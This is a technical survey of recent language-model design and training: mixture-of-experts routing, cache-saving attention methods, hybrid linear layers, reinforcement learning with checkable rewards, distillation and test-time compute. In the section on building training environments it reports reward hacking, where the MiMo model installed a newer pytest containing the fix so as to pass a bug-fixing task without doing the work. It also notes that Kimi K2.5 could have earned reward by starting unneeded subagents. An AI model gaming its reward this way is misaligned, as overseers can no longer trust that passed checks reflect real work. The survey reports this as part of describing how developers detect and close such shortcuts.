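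V4-Pro, the larger version of its successor, has 61 layers, each with 384 experts and one shared expert (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). In each layer, a token uses six of the 384 and the shared one. An expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters. Together, the experts have about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. The seven that a token uses in each layer add up to 28 billion of the 49 billion active parameters.

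Other makers of open-weight models have adopted the same design. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the largest of these models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The chip company NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion, and *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) has up to 375 billion.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
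| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

The stored parameters seem to help most with factual knowledge. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With both models at their highest reasoning effort, V4-Flash scored 94.8% and V4-Pro 95.2% on a 2026 mathematics contest, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, they scored 34.1% and 57.9%. DeepSeek attributes the difference to size, since a larger network can retain more of its pretraining data. But size can't be the whole explanation, because before post-training, the older DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower on the same factual test than V4-Flash (28.3% against 30.1%), although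 it has more than twice as many parameters.

Routing is the difficult part of the design. An expert that happens to get more tokens early in training improves faster, which raises its scores and brings it still more tokens, while other experts learn almost nothing. Imbalance also wastes time, because developers spread the experts over many chips and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip has. DeepSeek's main remedy is to add a small correction to each expert's score when the router makes its choice. Training raises the correction for experts that get too few tokens and lowers it for those that get too many. Developers have to tune the size of these adjustments, and Kimi (2026) says that K3 avoids this by calculating the allocation directly from the distribution of the scores.

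Even a balanced router can destabilise training. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's prediction error to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Training became stable when the router chose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This method slows training by about 20% while it is on, so DeepSeek's system turns it on only after a jump and later turns it off. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the method works.

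Using experts also adds communication between chips, because each token's vector has to travel to the chips with the right experts and back. Kimi recommends running K3 on at least 64 connected chips. K3 reduces the traffic by compressing each vector before sending it. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, the router uses all 7,168 numbers in a token's vector, while the experts work on a version with half as many.

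### The memory that a long text needs

To write a new token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These do not change, so the system stores them instead of computing them again at every step. The store is the key-value cache, and its size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

In a model with 60 layers, eight key-value heads of 128 numbers and two bytes per number, storing the keys and values for a million tokens takes 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 1,000,000 bytes, or about 246 GB. The first 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value.

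That is for one conversation. Many users can share one loaded copy of the model's parameters, but each needs a separate cache. In ordinary attention, the system also has to read the whole cache for every new token. With memory that delivers 8 terabytes per second, this alone takes 31 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 32 tokens a second.

The 246 GB figure already includes one way of saving memory. The imaginary model described earlier has 64 heads, each with its own queries, but each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. If every head had its own keys and values, the cache would take almost 2 terabytes. Grouping is the oldest of the current methods and is still common. K2-Horizon uses it with some additions of its own, so not all new models use the more radical designs described below.

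DeepSeek-V3 goes further with latent attention. For each token and layer, it stores a single short vector, from which the layer can reconstruct the keys and values for all heads. The vector has 576 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the grouped example, so the cache shrinks from 246 GB to 69 GB. Kimi K3 uses a version of the same method in some of its layers. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out in *Kimi K3* (2026) that latent attention saves work when a model writes but adds work when it processes a long prompt. This tradeoff suited chatbots that reason at length, but it suits agents less well because they mostly read.

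### Looking at fewer tokens

DeepSeek-V4 goes further and no longer attends to every earlier token individually. Its layers alternate between two kinds of attention. The first kind uses learned weights to merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small, low-precision component called an indexer then scores all the entries, and attention uses only the 1,024 with the highest scores. The second kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both kinds also use the latest 128 tokens unmerged, because recent words tend to matter most.

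In a text of a million tokens, a new token in V4-Pro therefore uses about 1,150 entries in each layer of the first kind and about 7,900 in each layer of the second. The cache is also smaller. About 30 layers each store 250,000 entries of a little under 600 bytes, which comes to about 4.3 GB, and the other layers and the indexer add little. This is consistent with DeepSeek's own estimate that the cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a model with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, since 2% of 246 GB is about 5 GB.

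DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, even though more of its parameters are active. V3.2 was already efficient, since it had latent and sparse attention. Total computation is still not fully proportional to the length of the text, because at a million tokens the indexer has to score a quarter of a million entries for every new token. The indexer's total work grows with the square of the text's length, though from a much lower starting point.

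Merging and skipping tokens could make a model miss things. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, has the best test of this. It compares two versions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one with full attention and one with sparse attention. The indexer in the sparse version averages blocks of four tokens and picks the best 512 blocks, and attention then uses the original tokens in those blocks. This saves computation but not storage, since any block might be needed later.

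The sparse version averaged 76.8% on eight general benchmarks, and the full version averaged 75.9%. The long-text results were more mixed. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right passage among eight very similar ones, the sparse version scored about a point lower at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens but clearly higher at a million, with 26.4% against 20.7%. Having fewer irrelevant tokens competing for attention weight perhaps helps, though the Qwen team did not test this. Both versions scored above 90% at 256,000 tokens but did poorly at a million, so a model may accept a million tokens and still be unable to use them reliably. DeepSeek likewise found that V4's retrieval held steady up to 128,000 tokens and declined beyond that.

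At a million tokens, Qwen's sparse attention ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention when processing a prompt and 4.9 times as fast when generating text. Those figures cover only the attention calculation, so the whole model speeds up less. There was no speedup below 64,000 tokens.

### Replacing most of the attention layers

A more drastic change removes the growing cache from most layers altogether. It starts from a small piece of algebra. Without the softmax, the output for token *t* is the sum of all earlier values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query:

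oₜ = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · qₜ) = ( Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

The sum in brackets does not depend on the query. The model can therefore keep it as a running total, a table of numbers S, and update it with each token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

In this method, called linear attention, each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, and the memory does not grow. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head. An ordinary head stores a key and a value for every token, which is 256 numbers, so its cache is larger than S after 64 tokens.

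The weakness is that everything goes into the same table. Suppose a text gives a value of 5 for some key and later corrects it to 2. Simple addition leaves 7 in the table, which is wrong either way. Newer designs use the delta rule, which first looks up what the table currently holds for the key and then writes only the difference:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ( vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ )kₜᵀ

The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. α sets how much of the old contents to keep, and β sets how much of the error to correct. With both at 1, the value in the example goes from 5 to 5 + (2 − 5) = 2, which is correct. With β at 0.5 instead, it goes to 3.5. Recent Qwen models use this rule under the name Gated DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention, used in Moonshot's models, has a separate α for each column of the table, so some kinds of information can last longer than others. NVIDIA's Nemotron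 models use Mamba-2, a type of state-space layer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that these layers also need only a constant amount of memory while generating text.

A table of fixed size cannot preserve every detail of an arbitrarily long text. Developers therefore build hybrids that keep some full attention layers for exact lookups, usually one for every three linear layers. Moonshot's experimental Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next both used this ratio in 2025, and Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next kept it. Kimi's summary of K3 lists 69 linear layers and 24 with latent attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which surveyed the published designs, found that one full layer in four was the most common ratio this year. In the 60-layer example, that would leave 15 layers with a cache and reduce the cache from 246 GB to 61 GB.

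*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training Qwen3.5, gives reasons for using three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. It reports that equal numbers waste cache memory, that a 7:1 ratio makes the model worse at recalling details, and that three teams arrived at 3:1 independently. Ordinary benchmarks would not have shown the benefit of this ratio. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested ratios from 24:1 to 3:1 in small models of 340 million parameters. On general language tasks, the best ratio was 6:1 for most kinds of linear layer and 24:1 for one, while Gated DeltaNet did best with no full attention, but the scores differed only slightly. The main reason to keep full attention is that it helps models recall details from long texts.

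The Qwen team unexpectedly found that a hybrid can be better as well as faster than a model with full attention. They trained three models, each with 25 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 480 billion tokens. One had full attention in every layer. In the other two, three out of four layers used a substitute that needs less computation. One model used Gated DeltaNet, and the other used a sliding window, which is ordinary attention limited to the last 128 tokens.

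| Design | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | EvalPlus (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.9% | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 51.2% | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 53.8% | 54.0% | 49.7% |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine benchmarks. The Qwen team cautions that the test does not show which component caused the improvement. The benchmarks also consist mostly of short questions, which are a poor measure of recall, and the models were small by current standards. Still, the result makes it unlikely that hybrids are merely a compromise for efficiency.

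The practical speed gain from hybrids is harder to determine. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention processed more tokens per second than ordinary attention only once the context reached about 8,000 tokens. For complete models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion parameters, served agents 2.34 times as fast as a Qwen3.5 model of similar size and 1.9 times as fast as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. But both Qwen models are also hybrids, so these figures don't measure the gain over full attention. They also reflect NVIDIA's other optimisations, such as storing numbers in four bits instead of sixteen, which alone made Nemotron 2.43 times as fast.

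Hybrids have drawbacks that the formulas do not show. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and an ordinary cache lets a system reuse its entries up to the point where two texts diverge. The table S summarises everything up to a single point, and the system cannot remove later tokens from it. SemiAnalysis describes the workaround for K3, in which the popular serving program vLLM saves a copy of S every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. So in practice the memory still grows with the text, though slowly. Hybrids are also harder to train. *What Broke & Why* describes a training run that crashed in the specialised code that Gated DeltaNet needs.

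Some side effects appear only late in training. Ordinary attention needs extra information about each token's position in the text. Linear layers process tokens in order, so a hybrid might not need that information, and K3 leaves it out of its full attention layers, according to SemiAnalysis. When the Qwen team tried omitting it, they saw almost no difference in pretraining. But after post-training, the model was much more likely to keep writing without ever stopping, so they put the information back.

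### Better connections between layers

Recent models also change how information passes from one layer to the next. In a standard transformer, every layer adds its output to a single running vector for each token. By the fiftieth layer, a useful result from the third is mixed with the outputs of all the layers in between. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keep four such vectors for each token. Learned weights control how each layer combines them and how it writes its output back. Kimi K3 uses attention to let a layer draw directly on the outputs of particular earlier layers.

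In the Qwen team's tests on models of 25 billion parameters, four vectors with fixed weights raised the benchmark average from 50.9% to 52.5%. Weights that depend on the token, together with some further refinements, raised it to 54.7%. That is about as much as the models gained from Gated DeltaNet, and it takes very little extra computation. However, the model has to move more data in and out of memory. Unrestricted mixing between the four vectors can also make signals grow from layer to layer until training fails, so DeepSeek had to restrict the mixing weights to keep them from amplifying the signals.

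The same tests showed that prediction error alone can mislead researchers choosing between designs. They often rely on it because it is easy to measure and varies smoothly. Letting the weights depend on the token barely reduced the error, from 1.596 to 1.594, yet it raised the benchmark average by two points. In another test, the team enlarged a set of lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. The error kept falling, but the benchmark scores levelled off, so further enlargement used more memory without improving them.

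### What cheaper long texts make possible

DeepSeek says it redesigned attention mainly to support long reasoning and agents. A reasoning model's intermediate steps go into the same cache as the rest of the text, so under ordinary attention each new step takes more computation than the last. Agents also add the results of every command they run to the cache. For its coding tests, DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens.

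Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, for a total of 400,000. The model needs the whole history at every step, and if it had to reprocess that history each time, it would process about 40 million tokens. Kimi charges $3 per million tokens of new input to K3, and $0.30 per million for tokens already in a cache. Without a cache, the input would cost about $121. Kimi reports that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work come from the cache, and at 90% the same input would cost about $23. Output costs extra in both cases.

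That cache has to stay in storage while the agent waits for a test to finish or a file to load. For 400,000 tokens, the imaginary model with grouped heads needs 98 GB, which is expensive to keep and slow to move. A cache as compact as DeepSeek-V4's takes about 2 GB, and DeepSeek keeps such caches on ordinary disks.

Letting a model reason for longer helps far more on some tasks than on others. DeepSeek tested V4-Pro in one mode without reasoning, limited to 8,000 tokens, and two with reasoning, limited to 128,000 and 384,000 tokens. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model scored 0.4%, 27.4% and 38.3%. On MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge, it scored 82.9%, 87.1% and 87.5%. DeepSeek had also trained the longest mode with a weaker penalty for length, so the modes differed in more than their limits. Developers are also still trying to use fewer tokens. DeepSeek promised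 "shorter outputs" from its October update to V4-Flash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

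## What has changed in how the models are trained and run?

Producing long texts became worthwhile when developers began to train models to reason at length. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a rival, R1, and published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning, perhaps because the pretraining data was mostly Chinese and English and nothing in the reward discouraged mixing.

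*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists o1 and R1 among the systems that made this kind of training central. Since then, developers have spent far more on training after pretraining, and users can have models use far more computation on each answer.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at each problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the known one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, the program runs tests instead of comparing answers.

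DeepSeek's method for learning from these rewards, which many others have adopted, is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Older methods need a second neural network to estimate how well the model ought to do on a problem. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In the form given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), each attempt has an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, μ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation.

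Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. A training step then makes every token in the correct attempts a little more probable and every token in the wrong ones a little less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on how much any token's probability can change keeps the training stable.

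Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets +1.73, as does the step that solved the problem. The method can still work because, over many attempts, useful steps occur more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is common when a problem is very hard or very easy for the model. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups, and a model that solves it 99% of the time will pass all eight just as often. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all correct or all wrong. Developers therefore need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and they need harder ones as it improves.

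When attempts disagree, GRPO gives the most weight to rare results. If only one of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this bias, which comes from dividing by σ. The bias seems to matter little in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the formula, including one without the division, and found similar performance.

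### How far the training scales

DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, according to Khatri and colleagues. That was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

Such increases add little to total training compute at first. From 3.75% of pretraining compute, reinforcement learning can grow about 27-fold before it uses as much compute as pretraining, and any further growth adds heavily to the total. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to its slower, pre-2024 pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update shows no sign of that yet, with time horizons still doubling every 3.6 months.

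Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with this kind of compute. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run that uses ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and a run that uses a hundred times C_mid achieves 99%. The second tenfold increase in compute therefore adds only 8% of the possible gain. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the second half.

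Many popular refinements helped the model approach the ceiling faster but hardly raised it. One numerical fix, however, raised it from 52% to 61%. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them had been calculating slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and the fix was to use more precise numbers in the last layer. Larger models also had higher ceilings. Most of these experiments used mathematics problems, and the longest runs were far smaller than those of the leading companies.

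*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, cost $2.6 million. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, or about $180,000 per point. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million, or about $53,000 per point. For the Pro model, generating the attempts and updating the parameters each accounted for a little under 44% of the cost, and grading accounted for the rest.

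### Building things to practise on

The ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' curve applies to a fixed set of problems, so one way to get past it is to add new problems. Training an agent requires an environment with files, tools and a program that checks the result, not just a question and an answer. DeepSeek used a standard training method for its V4.1-Flash model and put nearly all its effort into generating tasks and environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits these tasks and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training.

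*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which kind of variety matters most. The researchers trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, separately varying the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For an 8-billion-parameter model working on mathematics and code, their curves imply that doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the avoidable error, compared with 16% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts per task. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject tested. Environments helped most when they differed in substance, like two unrelated code repositories, and less when only the tools or rules differed. Extra tasks added almost nothing when there were few environments.

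Building environments that give the right reward is hard. Xiaomi makes many of its coding tasks from GitHub, where programmers record bugs and their fixes. The tests for a bug must fail before the fix and pass after it, with the same outcome in eight runs. An agent then attempts the task four times, and a second agent judges whether each attempt is correct. If the second agent disagrees with the tests, the tests may be too strict or too lax. For office work, Xiaomi's agents build imitations of business software that run locally and are easy to reset. For security tasks, the model has to trigger a particular known bug. A crash counts only if its type and location match the known bug's, because a complex program can crash in dozens of other ways.

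Models also find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. In one case, MiMo had to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing software. It installed a newer version of pytest and inspected the code, which already contained the fix. Xiaomi responded by deleting later versions from each project's history and restricting network access. It also had an agent search for remaining shortcuts, which found many that the company had never seen in training.

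The tasks have to be difficult as well as sound. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model DeepSeek used to generate a set of agent tasks solved only 12% of a sample of them, while the best closed models solved at most 62%. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved results on three outside tool-use benchmarks.

### Training agents on long tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps before it earns any reward, and an unprepared model may never get that far. Developers therefore usually start with imitation. In a small-scale example from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a stronger model attempted 5,000 planning tasks, and the researchers kept the 1,198 attempts that succeeded and followed the required format. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to imitate these attempts, then practised on 1,000 other tasks using GRPO, a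 reinforcement learning method, in groups of eight attempts with up to 60 tool calls per attempt.

*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier stage, called mid-training, in which a pretrained model learns from many examples of agents at work, which are rare in ordinary pretraining data. Without this stage, the model has to learn how to act as an agent while also learning what people want from it. Xiaomi also varied the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, so that the model's skills would not depend on one setup.

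Some models also learn to manage other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to divide work among subagents. Moonshot rewarded the model for the result, for time saved by working in parallel, and for subagents that finished their jobs. It gradually reduced the last two rewards to zero, because the model could otherwise have earned them by starting subagents it did not need.

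### How one model's work trains the next

In distillation, a model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). The teacher can provide a target for every token, which gives the student much more detailed information than the single number GRPO provides for a whole attempt.

DeepSeek used distillation to combine several specialists. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trained separate models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each with imitation followed by GRPO. A single student model then learned from all of them. The student wrote its own answers, and training reduced the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's at each token:

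D = Σ p_student · ln( p_student / p_teacher )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero if the two models assign them the same probabilities. If the student gives one token 80% and another 20%, and the teacher gives them 20% and 80%, the sum is 0.83. Because the student trains on text it generates, the teacher's probabilities can correct the student's mistakes, which a fixed collection of good solutions might never include.

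Distillation also connects generations of models. A model that has learned to solve hard problems can write the solutions, tasks and environments on which developers train its successor, but adding too much synthetic data can make results collapse. In measurements by He and colleagues, the limit was about 9.4 synthetic environments for each real one and 3.4 synthetic tasks for each real task, but only 1.4 synthetic attempts for each real attempt. They link the difference to how closely each kind of data is tied to something outside the model.

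### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

GRPO can only reinforce solutions the model already produces, so researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities or only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, then

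pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem that it solves only 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 99%. The trained models did better with a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

This can happen if training makes common successes more common and eliminates rare ones. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after training it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate rises from 16% to 45% when it gets one attempt at each problem, but falls from nearly 100% to 50% when it gets 256. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and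 found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

Several later studies reached similar conclusions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output probabilities rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO made 5.4% of problems newly solvable but lost 6.3% of those that the base model could solve. A modified version lost only 2.8%, so some of the loss is avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies the problems most at risk of being lost as those the base model rarely solves.

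The best evidence on the other side is *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a programming language based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Plain GRPO didn't help, as expected when every reward is zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After this warm-up, they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family. In separate experiments, they trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Those skills carried over to harder problems and to new combinations, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of idea.

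Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a study of unusually long training that found new solutions to puzzles on which the base model had done badly. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got similar results in mathematics in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then trained it with GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The method includes some distillation, which Yue and colleagues had found can add new ways of reasoning, so the results do not show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

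The two positions are closer than they seem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the simple skills that make them up. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so even a test with 256 attempts would almost always find no successes. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. A task that was practically out of reach becomes feasible, even though the model could already do every step.

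Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied GRPO. When the network practised only the rare digits, its pass@k rose at first, then fell as it forgot the common ones. They found the same tradeoff in language models, where training on hard problems teaches the model new solutions, but long training on them makes it worse at easy ones. The model gains overall in an unfamiliar subject, where it has little to forget, but in mathematics, where base models are already good, the losses can hide the gains.

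Most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can add abilities, especially in unfamiliar subjects and with partial credit or long training, but that short training on familiar mathematics mainly improves reliability. Nearly all these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and much less training than the leading companies use, so they provide little evidence of how the balance between new abilities and reliability has shifted in the largest models.

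### Spending more computation on each answer

A solution that appears once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can identify it, which is a central problem for test-time compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes between longer reasoning within one answer, repeated revision, and parallel attempts. Longer reasoning can help a great deal on hard mathematics, as the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed. The gains from revision and parallel attempts depend heavily on how they are done.

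*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks and compared them with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used extra computation to write three answers and choose one. In the app tasks, where it could not undo its actions, it compared several plans and carried out only one.

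| Task | Flash, one attempt | Flash, extra computation | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.7% (5.1 cents) | 86.7% (17.6 cents) | 95.0% (10.3 cents) |
| Programming | 99.0% (1.3 cents) | 96.0% (7.7 cents) | 93.0% (2.8 cents) |
| Tasks in apps | 48.7% (2.0 cents) | 50.6% (2.6 cents) | 92.5% (9.7 cents) |

Flash gained ten points in mathematics, but asking Opus once would have been cheaper and more accurate. In programming, Flash was already almost perfect, and the extra computation made it slightly worse.

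The method of choosing an answer caused much of the trouble. On the programming tasks, the five models together solved 419 out of 500 with one attempt each. When they wrote three programs and chose among them, the total fell to 376, mainly because the choosing step often returned no usable answer. Submitting the first program in such cases would have raised the total to 437. A simpler rule, running the three programs on the examples in the task and keeping the one that passed the most, gave 453 at a lower cost.

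Revision gets riskier as a model improves. Suppose a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers when it revises, but spoils 5% of its right ones. If 60% of its first answers are right, it gains 8 percentage points and loses 3. At 80%, it gains 4 and loses 4, and above 80%, revision lowers its accuracy. On tasks in apps, having Flash review its work every two steps reduced its success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%.

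### Teams of agents

Each tenfold increase in the compute used for parallel attempts also adds less than the one before. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that teams of agents working in parallel make better use of a large compute budget. They gave 100 agents, all running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, 12 hours on tasks where a program could score every attempt, such as speeding up code and formalising a proof. The agents worked alone, in ten teams of ten, or, on four of the tasks, as one team of 100. Members of a team shared notes on a forum and had no manager.

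The ten teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, scoring 27% higher on average. They also beat the single large team on all four tasks where the researchers tried one, by 8% to 30%. A small team does better on average than one agent, and running ten teams still gives ten chances of an unusually good result. The largest gain was in formalising a proof, where the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. At equal cost, teams of the small model also beat agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. Giving agents more time helped much less. On one task, doubling the session from 6 to 12 hours raised an agent's average score from 52.0 to 52.7.

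Ordinary software development is less suited to this approach, because no program can determine which version is best and the parts have to fit together. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs and scored the results with hidden tests. Letting an agent use subagents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

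Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but there was often a simpler way to get a similar gain. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to try out the original thoroughly before starting, it passed 75%. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without that advice, and subagents added only two percentage points. Across the hard tasks, single agents running the newer model worked longer and checked more of their own work before stopping.

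## How much of the progress comes from better algorithms?

A new model usually uses both more compute and better methods than its predecessor, so it is hard to tell which improved the results. Researchers separate the two by estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. If they would have needed three times as much as the new model used, the new methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

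In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain from a new training method as a function f(C), where C is the compute used with the old method. The new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C) compute. Most earlier work treated f as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C, which changes the answer a great deal.

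"Effective compute" is the compute actually used multiplied by the gain. A developer who triples its compute and also finds methods with a gain of 3 has nine times as much effective compute as before.

### From 3 times a year to 60

The best-known estimate, from 2024, is by Anson Ho and colleagues. They gathered data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical formula relating each model's performance to its compute and its date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. They put the total gain for the period at about 22,000 times.

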